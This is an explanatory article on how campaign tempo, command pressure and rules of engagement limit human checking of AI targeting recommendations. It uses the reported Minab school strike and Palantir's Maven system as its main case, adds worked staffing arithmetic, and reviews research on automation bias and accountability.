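# How tempo, command pressure and rules of engagement discourage analysts from questioning machine outputs

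## Who checks a machine's target recommendation, and how can a doubt be raised?

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and judging the result. Staffs have used computers in this work for decades, and more recently they have adopted software that learns from large amounts of data and proposes people, vehicles or buildings to attack. This software is one type of AI decision-support system, a program that analyses military data and offers people assessments, target recommendations or courses of action. The forces that use these systems generally describe them as aids and say that a person checks the output and makes the decision.

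How well a machine's recommendation is checked depends partly on the analyst and partly on the campaign's operational tempo, command pressure and rules of engagement. Operational tempo is the rate at which a force plans and carries out operations. Command pressure means orders, production targets, career incentives and expectations from superiors that favour one answer or a faster one. Rules of engagement are a government's or commander's orders on when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. Any of these can result in a missed error, even when the analyst is competent and attentive.

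### What the software produces

Older decision-support systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a sceptical officer could check it by hand. Systems that learn from data extract statistical patterns instead, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

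The outputs vary a good deal. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey what militaries have or may soon have:

- Object detection picks out tanks, aircraft or soldiers in images and video.
- Data fusion combines many feeds into one picture. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors and social media, and alerts users when conditions that they have set come true. The US military's Maven Smart System is of this family.
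- Scoring systems estimate how likely a person is to be a threat, as Israel's Lavender reportedly does, and ranking puts the highest scores at the top of a list.
- Large language models draft briefings and reports.

Each kind of system fails differently. A face-recognition system can match the wrong man, and a system that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech can mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one. This is why Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type does not automatically apply to another. The same is true of checking, since an analyst who knows how to test a detection in a photograph may not know how to test a score.

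Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. If a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only when a person accepts the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, therefore conclude that safeguards for decision support must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. They also show that the same equipment can be either kind of system, depending on its settings, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements. For example, the US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target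 that the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

### One nomination, from sensor to strike

In an invented example, a drone films a walled compound, and detection software marks long crates on two trucks in the yard. A fusion system links the address to a telephone that a rocket unit once used and proposes the compound as a rocket store. This proposal is a target nomination, a suggestion to consider a person, place or object for attack. It now enters the targeting cycle, which consists of setting objectives, finding, checking, approving and striking a target, and assessing the result.

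Armed forces divide the targeting cycle in different ways. The fullest public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which has six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other means, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment. It describes how the process should run, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

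The operator who first sees the compound as a possible target probably sees an image, a label and perhaps a confidence figure. Staff can then discard the detection, keep the sensors on it, pass it on, or put the site on the no-strike list, which records places that international law or the rules of engagement protect. They can do this only for what reaches the screen, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that software that prioritises targets also influences which ones a user looks at.

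An analyst opens an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on the compound. The folder is built up in basic, intermediate and advanced stages. Each stage requires a minimum set of data, and a nomination that lacks it should go no further. The analyst can ask for another drone pass, send the file back or recommend dropping it. A command may assign this work to other organisations, but under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) it remains responsible for making sure the results meet its requirements.

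**Outside reviewers.** The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, mainly where the risk of mistaking its function is high or where civilians also use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because it would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' replies do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. If an agency writes that it doubts the crates hold rockets, the strike can still lawfully proceed under the doctrine.

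A validation board or similar body can reject a nominated target outright. It tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the target passes, the board places it on a list of targets open to attack or on a list with restrictions. But the board works largely from the target's folder, so a compound wrongly described there as a rocket store, which is a lawful target, can pass every legal test.

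Military lawyers advise on the law and the rules of engagement, and they can recommend against a strike but cannot veto it. *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, an account from the US European Command, states that legal advisers neither approve nor disapprove targets and that the final decision is always the commander's.

**The commander.** Staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander then approves the draft target list, with or without changes, or rejects it. Staff condense the long folders of evidence into target briefs, and the commander normally hears only a summary of the whole plan. Under the doctrine, intelligence agencies should get another chance to voice concerns before the decision, especially if much time has passed since validation. But the doctrine also cautions commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make the whole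 list ineffective, which counts against acting on a late doubt about a single compound.

**The strike crew** and its controllers see coordinates, orders and a live sensor picture. They confirm the earlier decisions and may have to change or cancel the mission. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. For fleeting targets, many of these steps are shorter or run in parallel. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the doctrine provides for a much shorter approval process.

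The analyst sees the most evidence but has the least say in the decision, which rests mainly with a commander who sees the least evidence. The analyst's doubt therefore has to reach the commander, in writing or in a briefing, without being softened on the way. The law gives some weight to passing on such doubts. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) takes the position that software may inform decisions such as whether a person is a lawful target but must not replace human judgement in them.

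### Two standards that set how much checking a strike needs

Rules of engagement can be specific. One order might let a pilot fire on a truck that is launching rockets but require a general's approval to fire on any building. Two of the standards in these rules matter most for checking.

Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target's identity that the rules require before an attack. One command might require two independent sources that the compound stores rockets, while another might accept the telephone link alone. The 2018 doctrine defines the term by method, as identification from observing and analysing a target's characteristics, and gives no percentage of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussion tends to treat the required certainty as a threshold, a point at which the attacker is certain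 enough.

A casualty threshold, which US forces have called a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. For example, if a colonel may approve strikes with an expected toll of up to two, a compound with an estimate of five goes to a general. Similarly, under the 2018 doctrine, a target whose expected collateral damage exceeds a regional command's criteria goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the same doctrine, casualty figures alone must not determine whether a strike is authorised or sent upwards. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting (2026)* warns of a drift towards relying on computed estimates in place of the contextual judgement that the law calls for. Because the threshold applies to the estimate, if software misses a family in the back room, the harm is understated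 and the file may never reach the senior officer who might have caught the error.

### How people misjudge a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the analyst accepts the rocket-store label although the film shows farm workers unloading the crates. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, the software draws no box around the children in the yard, and nobody looks for them. Experiments can measure how often people defer to wrong advice, and the rate varies with the task.

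The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. An officer who saw the detector mistake a tractor for a launcher last week may dismiss its correct warning today that a building is a clinic. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, can occur without a machine. An analyst who has been told that a compound belongs to a rocket unit is more likely to mistake long crates for rockets.

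Real cases are not always easy to classify. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues attribute the error to a bias against the automation. Confirmation bias could equally explain it, since the crew was already fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of an assault that weekend.

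### What a successful challenge needs

Suppose the crates hold irrigation pipe. For the analyst's doubt to save the compound, four things have to happen:

1. The analyst notices that something may be wrong.
2. The analyst has the time and the data to check it.
3. The analyst is willing to object.
4. The objection can stop the strike, because it reaches someone with the power to do so, in time, and that person acts on it.

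If, to use invented numbers, each of the four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it have held, the doubt succeeds about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If analysts always noticed the error but the other three chances stayed the same, the doubt would still succeed only 51 per cent of the time. This is why a force can train its analysts well in spotting errors and still strike the compound.

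Automation bias mainly affects the first condition. It can also affect the second, because someone who trusts the label will not ask for another drone pass, but it does little to explain why an analyst who has found the error stays silent, or why a commander overrules one who speaks up. Tempo, command pressure and rules of engagement can each prevent any of the conditions from being met. The table gives one plausible mechanism to look for in each case, but does not show how common these mechanisms are.

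| Condition | Tempo | Command pressure | Rules of engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The analyst skims a long queue | Staff learn to look for reasons to approve | The checklist covers one attribute, so nobody looks at the rest |
| Time and data | The strike slot comes before a second drone pass | A daily quota leaves no hours for doubtful files | One source suffices, so nobody requests another |
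| Willingness | An objection holds up everyone downstream | Objecting damages a career | The file meets the written standard, so the objector has nothing to cite |
| Power to stop | The message arrives after the weapon has left | The commander hears the doubt and wants the strike anyway | The analyst's view is only advisory |

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, argues that when recommendations come faster than people can question them, there is less room for deliberation and human judgement risks becoming a procedure.

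### A person's bias and an organisation's instruction

An outside observer cannot tell whether an operator trusts a machine too much or is following orders to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues trace much of this to the US Army, whose 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode. Critics faulted the Army's training for drilling crews by rote instead of exercising their judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged confidence in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. This was an error of commission, but it was also roughly what the Army had taught operators to do.

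The instruction seemed reasonable because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time, and a crew that stops to deliberate may die. But the same habits caused trouble when crews encountered friendly aircraft. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

One rough test is whether another well-trained person in the same position, under the same orders, would have done the same. If not, the fault lies mostly with the individual, and the remedy is to set qualification standards that make users learn what the system can and cannot do, as Kahn and colleagues propose. If the other person would have done the same, a course on automation bias will change little, because the crew will go back to a default console mode and drills that encourage them to rely on the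 machine. The organisation then has to rewrite its guidance, and Kahn and colleagues recommend reviewing such policies regularly as the technology changes.

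## How does a fast campaign take away the time to check?

Patriot crews have to act before an incoming missile arrives, but in an air campaign the attacker's leaders set much of the deadline themselves by choosing how many targets to strike and how soon. Some publicly available figures from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, indicate how that choice affects the time for checking. Officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry into the campaign's strike on a school at Minab attribute it partly to haste.

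### What the Maven Smart System does

US staffs reportedly ran much of the campaign's targeting through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that draws on anonymous officials. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews in the sequence from sensor to strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that it can suggest possible targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the munitions and fuel each would need. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a March video how a user moves a detected object into a queue for commanders to consider. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising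 to follow the law when using AI*, reports Stanley saying that staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did. Lyngaas's sources say that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Albergotti describes a narrower job, in which Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, calls it an additional reasoning layer within Maven. An analyst would check these functions differently, because a wrongly flagged building appears on the screen but a line missing from a summary, such as one about a new wall, does not. None of the three accounts reports that Claude handled the Minab file.

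The best-known measure of the labour Maven saves comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps first tested the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 the corps had a team of 20 doing targeting work that took 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for Maven.

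The comparison measures labour, and it comes from an Army process built around artillery and missiles. Planning air strikes is significantly more complex, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, and normally needs 72 hours' notice. The two headcounts also don't show how many of the 2,000 people examined evidence and how many copied data from one system to another. The corps lost little checking if most of the people it shed were copying data, but if a few hundred looked at the evidence, even briefly, it lost a few hundred chances to notice an error.

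### How fast the campaign ran

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, published running totals of the targets it struck. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day.

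The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from press reports, including the Bloomberg investigation. It fits what General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, said about the command's preparations. He said CENTCOM had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran.

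The pace then dropped. CENTCOM's totals work out at roughly 460 targets a day over the first 13 days, 310 a day over the next 16 and 220 a day over the last nine.

More than 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets, which US forces attacked immediately when they emerged during the fighting. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave that number on 8 April, the news site LatestLY reported. The other 9,000 or so presumably came from lists staff had drawn up beforehand.

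### How many checks fit into a day

A short formula relates pace to checking:

*checks possible in a day = reviewers × minutes each one works ÷ minutes per check*

Suppose a command has 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, and a proper check takes 30 minutes (the staffing and check time are invented). Together the reviewers work 14,400 minutes a day, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. They can properly check 480 of those targets in a day, leaving 520 without a proper check.

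The commander can delay the other 520 strikes, which would take the same team a little over one more day to check. The command can instead increase the number of reviewers from 20 to 42. Otherwise the reviewers have to shorten each check to about 14 minutes. The first two options need a decision from someone senior and have visible drawbacks. Shorter checks need no decision, because reviewers who face a full queue and a fixed deadline will speed up without being told to. It takes experiments to measure how much worse people judge when hurried, but some kinds of check cannot be done in 14 minutes.

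Staff could also sort the files by risk. They might spend 10 minutes on every target and use the remaining 4,400 minutes to give 220 doubtful targets another 20 minutes each. This works well if the wrong files look doubtful, but a building that the database has wrongly listed as a naval facility for years does not look doubtful.

The next table applies the campaign's real pace to the same invented team, as if reviewers had checked each target on the day of the strike.

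| Period | Targets struck per day (approximate) | Minutes per target for 20 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 14 |
| Average of days 1–13 | 460 | 31 |
| Average of days 14–29 | 310 | 46 |
| Average of days 30–38 | 220 | 65 |

On these numbers, the team is badly short of time only at the start. But the review need not happen at the same rate as the strikes, because staff prepared many of the targets before the war, some of them years before. If a command spread the review of 1,000 targets over ten days, the same 20 people would have 144 minutes for each. The time available to review these targets depends on how long before the strike commanders finalize the list. If they are still adding and reordering targets two days ahead, and everything needs a fresh look, the team is back to 29 minutes each.

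Unlike planned targets, dynamic targets can't be checked in advance. Analysts can review a rocket launcher's position only once the launcher arrives, and they must finish before it leaves. A team with hours to spare over the day may still have only five minutes to check that launcher.

The formula also leaves out waiting time. An analyst who wants a new satellite image may spend two minutes requesting it and then wait six hours for the satellite to pass. Extra reviewers do not shorten that wait. The 72-hour air planning cycle leaves time for this, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI tools as a chance to revisit that timeline. A shorter cycle could leave too little time for the image to arrive.

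### The strike on the school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the installation's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Bloomberg investigation describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

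Reports of the number of dead vary:

- **156.** Minab's prosecutor gave this as the final toll in early April, as relayed by DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It comprises 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.
- **More than 150, including at least 123 children.** This is the count in Bloomberg's September investigation. An earlier Bloomberg article, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), had estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all.
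- **At least 168.** Livingstone attributes this number to UN and Iranian officials and adds that more than 100 of the dead were under 12. Lyngaas attributes the same number to Iranian state media, but for children alone.
- **182.** ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) counts 168 students and 14 teachers.
- **168 to 180.** Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports this range as the Iranian government's claim. It also quotes an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who said that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any number.
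- **More than 165.** This is the figure in ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
- **A reported 175, including 120 children.** Members of Congress used these figures in a letter of 8 October that the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) published.

Some of the variation seems to come from confusion over categories, since 168 is given both as the total toll and as the number of children. Only the prosecutor, an official of one of the warring states, gives a full breakdown. The number of children varies less, and most of the later reports put it at 120 to 123.

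The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame and said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Bloomberg's sources say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American.

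CENTCOM built the target coordinates from outdated material supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, whom the *New York Times* cited in a report relayed by ARY News. In 2019 an analyst looking at possible targets in Iran had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database. Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with its old label as an IRGC facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

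Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike to confirm that they were legitimate. This is an inference from common practice, and none of them claims to have seen the Minab review. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images in fine detail, but the sources do not know whether anyone did. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

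Albergotti concluded in an article on 18 March that people were to blame and AI was not, because analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them where targeteers would look. Later evidence supports the article's account of the data but makes it less clear that AI was not to blame. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

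These accounts can all be true if people let the label go out of date, the software passed it on, and some staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound. That last mistake would be an error of omission. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The addition suggests that Maven had no equivalent check in February.

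Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. This may be true of a system set up to make those checks, but it does not describe what Maven reportedly did at Minab.

On 12 March, 121 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about civilian casualties, asking how far US forces had used AI in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. The Pentagon answered that an officer from outside CENTCOM's chain of command would investigate and that Congress would receive the results. The investigator submitted the report in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and in June it was still under review at CENTCOM. Senators then tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed it over, and lawmakers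 again demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The fullest official finding so far came in September from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another that day at Lamerd were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman answered that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

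The letter of 8 October asked when Congress would get the full findings, when the public would get an unclassified version, and which targeting practices the Pentagon had changed since February, with answers due by 26 October. A week after the letter, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited Bloomberg reporting that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to deliver the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would decide when the report was complete. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on *The Atlantic*, reported that the government had still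 given no reasons for the strike as of 22 November.

### Did the pace prevent a check?

The strongest public evidence that the fast campaign took away time to check comes from officials in the Pentagon inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, and they said this order left less time to finalise targets and created an urgency that contributed to the error. These officials have seen the evidence, and no named official has publicly contradicted them. But they are anonymous, they said they could share only part of what they knew, and they describe general time pressure. They do not identify a planned check of the Minab file that was dropped for lack of time.

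The only check they identify as missing is a review by the staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm. They attribute this to staff cuts and a decision to keep that team out of planning. Such reviews were routine by then but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether the team would have raised questions about the site.

No public evidence shows that anyone overrode an analyst's doubt. The analyst in 2019 noticed the change, had time to look at it and was willing to write it down, which met three of the four conditions for a successful challenge. The challenge failed because the remark never reached anyone who could act on it. This was nearly seven years before the war, when no campaign was limiting the time to check. The later reviews also took place before the war, so having time was not enough to produce a good check.

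This suggests that what a reviewer checks can matter more than how long the check takes. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes rereading an outdated file will probably confirm it, whereas one who spent five minutes looking at a recent image or searching for the address online might have found the school, which according to Albergotti appeared even in Iranian business listings.

Even if no one skipped a check, tempo still contributed. An error in a target database does no harm until someone acts on it. In a slow campaign, a force strikes a few targets at a time, so the first bad strike can prompt someone to re-examine the rest. If one file in 200 were wrong (an invented rate), a list of 1,000 targets would contain five errors. A force that struck the whole list in 24 hours would act on all five before it had learned from the first.

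### The military case for speed

Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, wrote on 11 March that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He published no measurements and did not say which processes he meant. Bloomberg's sources described a similar but smaller speedup. They said drawing up lists of proposed targets took staff hours in past conflicts, while before the attack on Iran much of that work took several minutes in Maven.

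The benefit of speed is clearest for aircrew. Brennan reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time for threat intelligence to reach aircrew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers more than 130 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a warning that takes that long may arrive after the crew has flown past the missile battery.

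Speed also served the attack, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. If CENTCOM had spread the first day's 1,000 targets over three days, Iranian crews could have moved their launchers out of garrison and fired them at American troops and at cities in the region. Commanders who have had to wait for targets also have good reason to want faster analysis. Kurilla recalls that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data to find targets slowed operations in Afghanistan.

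But these arguments do not all cover the same kind of decision. A false warning sends a pilot on a detour, while a false target nomination can kill a classroom of children, so it makes sense to pass on warnings in seconds and nominations more slowly. Delay also does less harm when the target is a walled compound that will still be there tomorrow than when it is a launcher that may be gone in ten minutes. The case for striking a fixed building on the first day rests on what its occupants might do if they had warning, and planners can weigh that building by building. The site at Minab was on the first-day list because the IRGC's naval arm, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was a high priority, but nobody could have justified striking the school itself on those grounds.

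### Who decides how to spend the time that software saves?

Defenders of these systems can reply that a machine which sorts data in seconds gives people more time to think. As arithmetic this is correct. Take the invented team of 20 again, and suppose now that each target needs 40 minutes of sorting by hand as well as a 30-minute check. The team gets through about 205 targets a day. Then software cuts the sorting to two minutes, and the command has to choose what to do with the saving:

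| Choice | Reviewers | Targets per day | Minutes of checking per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software | 20 | 205 | 30 |
| Check each target for longer | 20 | 205 | 68 |
| Strike more targets | 20 | 450 | 30 |
| Employ fewer people | 10 | 205 | 33 |
| Strike 1,000 targets a day | 20 | 1,000 | 12 |

With the same software, the length of a check can more than double or fall by more than half, depending on how many targets the commander orders and how many reviewers the command employs.

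Public statements mostly say that these tools save time and staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of the tools and expect them to maintain quality and human judgement, list the benefits for air planning as lower manpower needs, a faster process and more flexibility. The XVIII Airborne Corps comparison is also about headcount. Lyngaas, however, reports that more data meant more people were needed to review and approve potential targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

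If the officials in the inquiry are right, Maven cut the work on target lists in the Iran campaign from hours to minutes during the same weeks that the order for a massive assault shortened the time for finalising them. Any time the software saved evidently did not go into a check that caught the error at Minab.

Analysts had little say in how much time they had to check targets. The White House chose the scale of the assault, CENTCOM's planners chose what to strike on the first day, and the Pentagon decided how many people to assign to review. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also treats speed as a choice, and likens the present approach to sprinting with scissors. When an order sets the number of targets and the date but no minimum for checking, analysts who run short of time have to check less.

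## How does pressure from commanders make objecting costly?

An analyst who has time to check a target and finds something wrong still has to tell someone more senior, who may want the strike. How much the analyst stands to lose by objecting depends on production goals, rank, career evaluation, official backing for the software, and what people later learn about whether the objection was right. Nobody has published measurements of how much each of these factors matters inside a targeting staff, so the argument that they matter rests largely on reasoning.

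### What an analyst stands to lose

Suppose a command expects an analyst to finish 24 files in a 12-hour shift, or one every 30 minutes (the figures are invented). One doubtful file that needs two extra hours reduces the day's total to 20. If the command counts finished files, rejecting that file counts as much as approving it. But a command under the kind of pressure for targets that Israeli officers have reportedly described in Gaza might count approved targets instead. An analyst who rejects the file would then have worked on it for two and a half hours without adding to the count.

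Rank also makes objecting harder because the senior person often knows more. A colonel may have read a report on the compound that the analyst isn't cleared to see, so deferring to the colonel is often reasonable. But the analyst usually can't tell whether such a report exists. The objection may also have to go through a supervisor, who decides whether to pass it on to the colonel and how to word it.

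The superior who hears the objection may also write or influence the analyst's performance report. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that evaluation criteria, career risk and the atmosphere in a command shape behaviour as powerfully as software design does. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command. The essay offers no data on promotions, and some commanders surely reward people who catch errors. Still, an analyst who objects risks their own career, and a correct objection benefits strangers who will never hear of it.

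Objecting becomes even riskier once a command has adopted a system and its generals have praised it, because an analyst who disputes an output may seem to be disputing their judgement as well. Approving the output is safer, since the analyst can later cite the system as the reason. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids can weaken users' sense of moral responsibility, especially when they see the interface as a legitimate authority. Outside the military, MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input made people feel less responsible for racially biased outcomes.

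People do not always defer to machines, though. In an experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 Australian officer cadets watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of detection software, and some labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. But the cadets could see the stranger for themselves and had been told that labels could be incorrect. An analyst looking at a threat score has less evidence to judge by, and a general may have told them that the system works.

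### Why a correct objection often leaves no proof

Commanders and analysts also learn more about some mistakes than about others. The table shows what evidence each outcome is likely to leave. It is based on reasoning about how strikes work, not on a study of targeting staffs.

| | The target is genuine | The target is a civilian building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The analyst approves and the strike goes ahead** | An exploding rocket store confirms the decision | People die, and the error may come out, sometimes months later |
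| **The analyst objects and the strike stops** | The launcher fires the next day, and everyone knows who held up the strike | Nothing happens, and often nobody finds out that the analyst was right |

Say an analyst makes 20 objections in a year and is right about 15 of them. Three of the five wrongly spared targets later turn up firing rockets. Of the 15 correct objections, only one ever gets confirmed, when a drone happens to film children leaving the building. The commander now knows of three costly mistakes and one success. On that evidence the analyst is wrong three times out of four, when in fact the analyst is right three times out of four. (These numbers are also invented.)

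The analyst sees the same evidence and may conclude that it is better to object less. The software also looks better than it is, because when an analyst stops a false nomination, no civilian death exposes the error, and the system's record omits it unless someone logs it.

The imbalance is smaller when an objection leads to a further check instead of ending the matter. If the analyst asks for another drone pass and it shows a playground, there is proof before the strike that the objection was correct. The analyst gets the least feedback when a commander drops a doubtful target and sends the drone elsewhere. A wrongful strike can also become highly visible, as Minab did, although the Pentagon held back its findings for months.

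### Does having to answer for a decision make people check it?

If analysts approve too easily because objecting has drawbacks for them, a command could try to make approval more demanding by requiring them to justify it. Psychologists call this accountability. In work for NASA, a group including Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how it affects automation bias.

Students in one experiment followed most of an automated aid's wrong instructions even though no superior was pressing them to agree with it. As Skitka describes it in *Automation*, the 80 students were not held accountable for their performance. Each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. Of six events that the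 aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for the others.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on accountability in 2000. According to the summary in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

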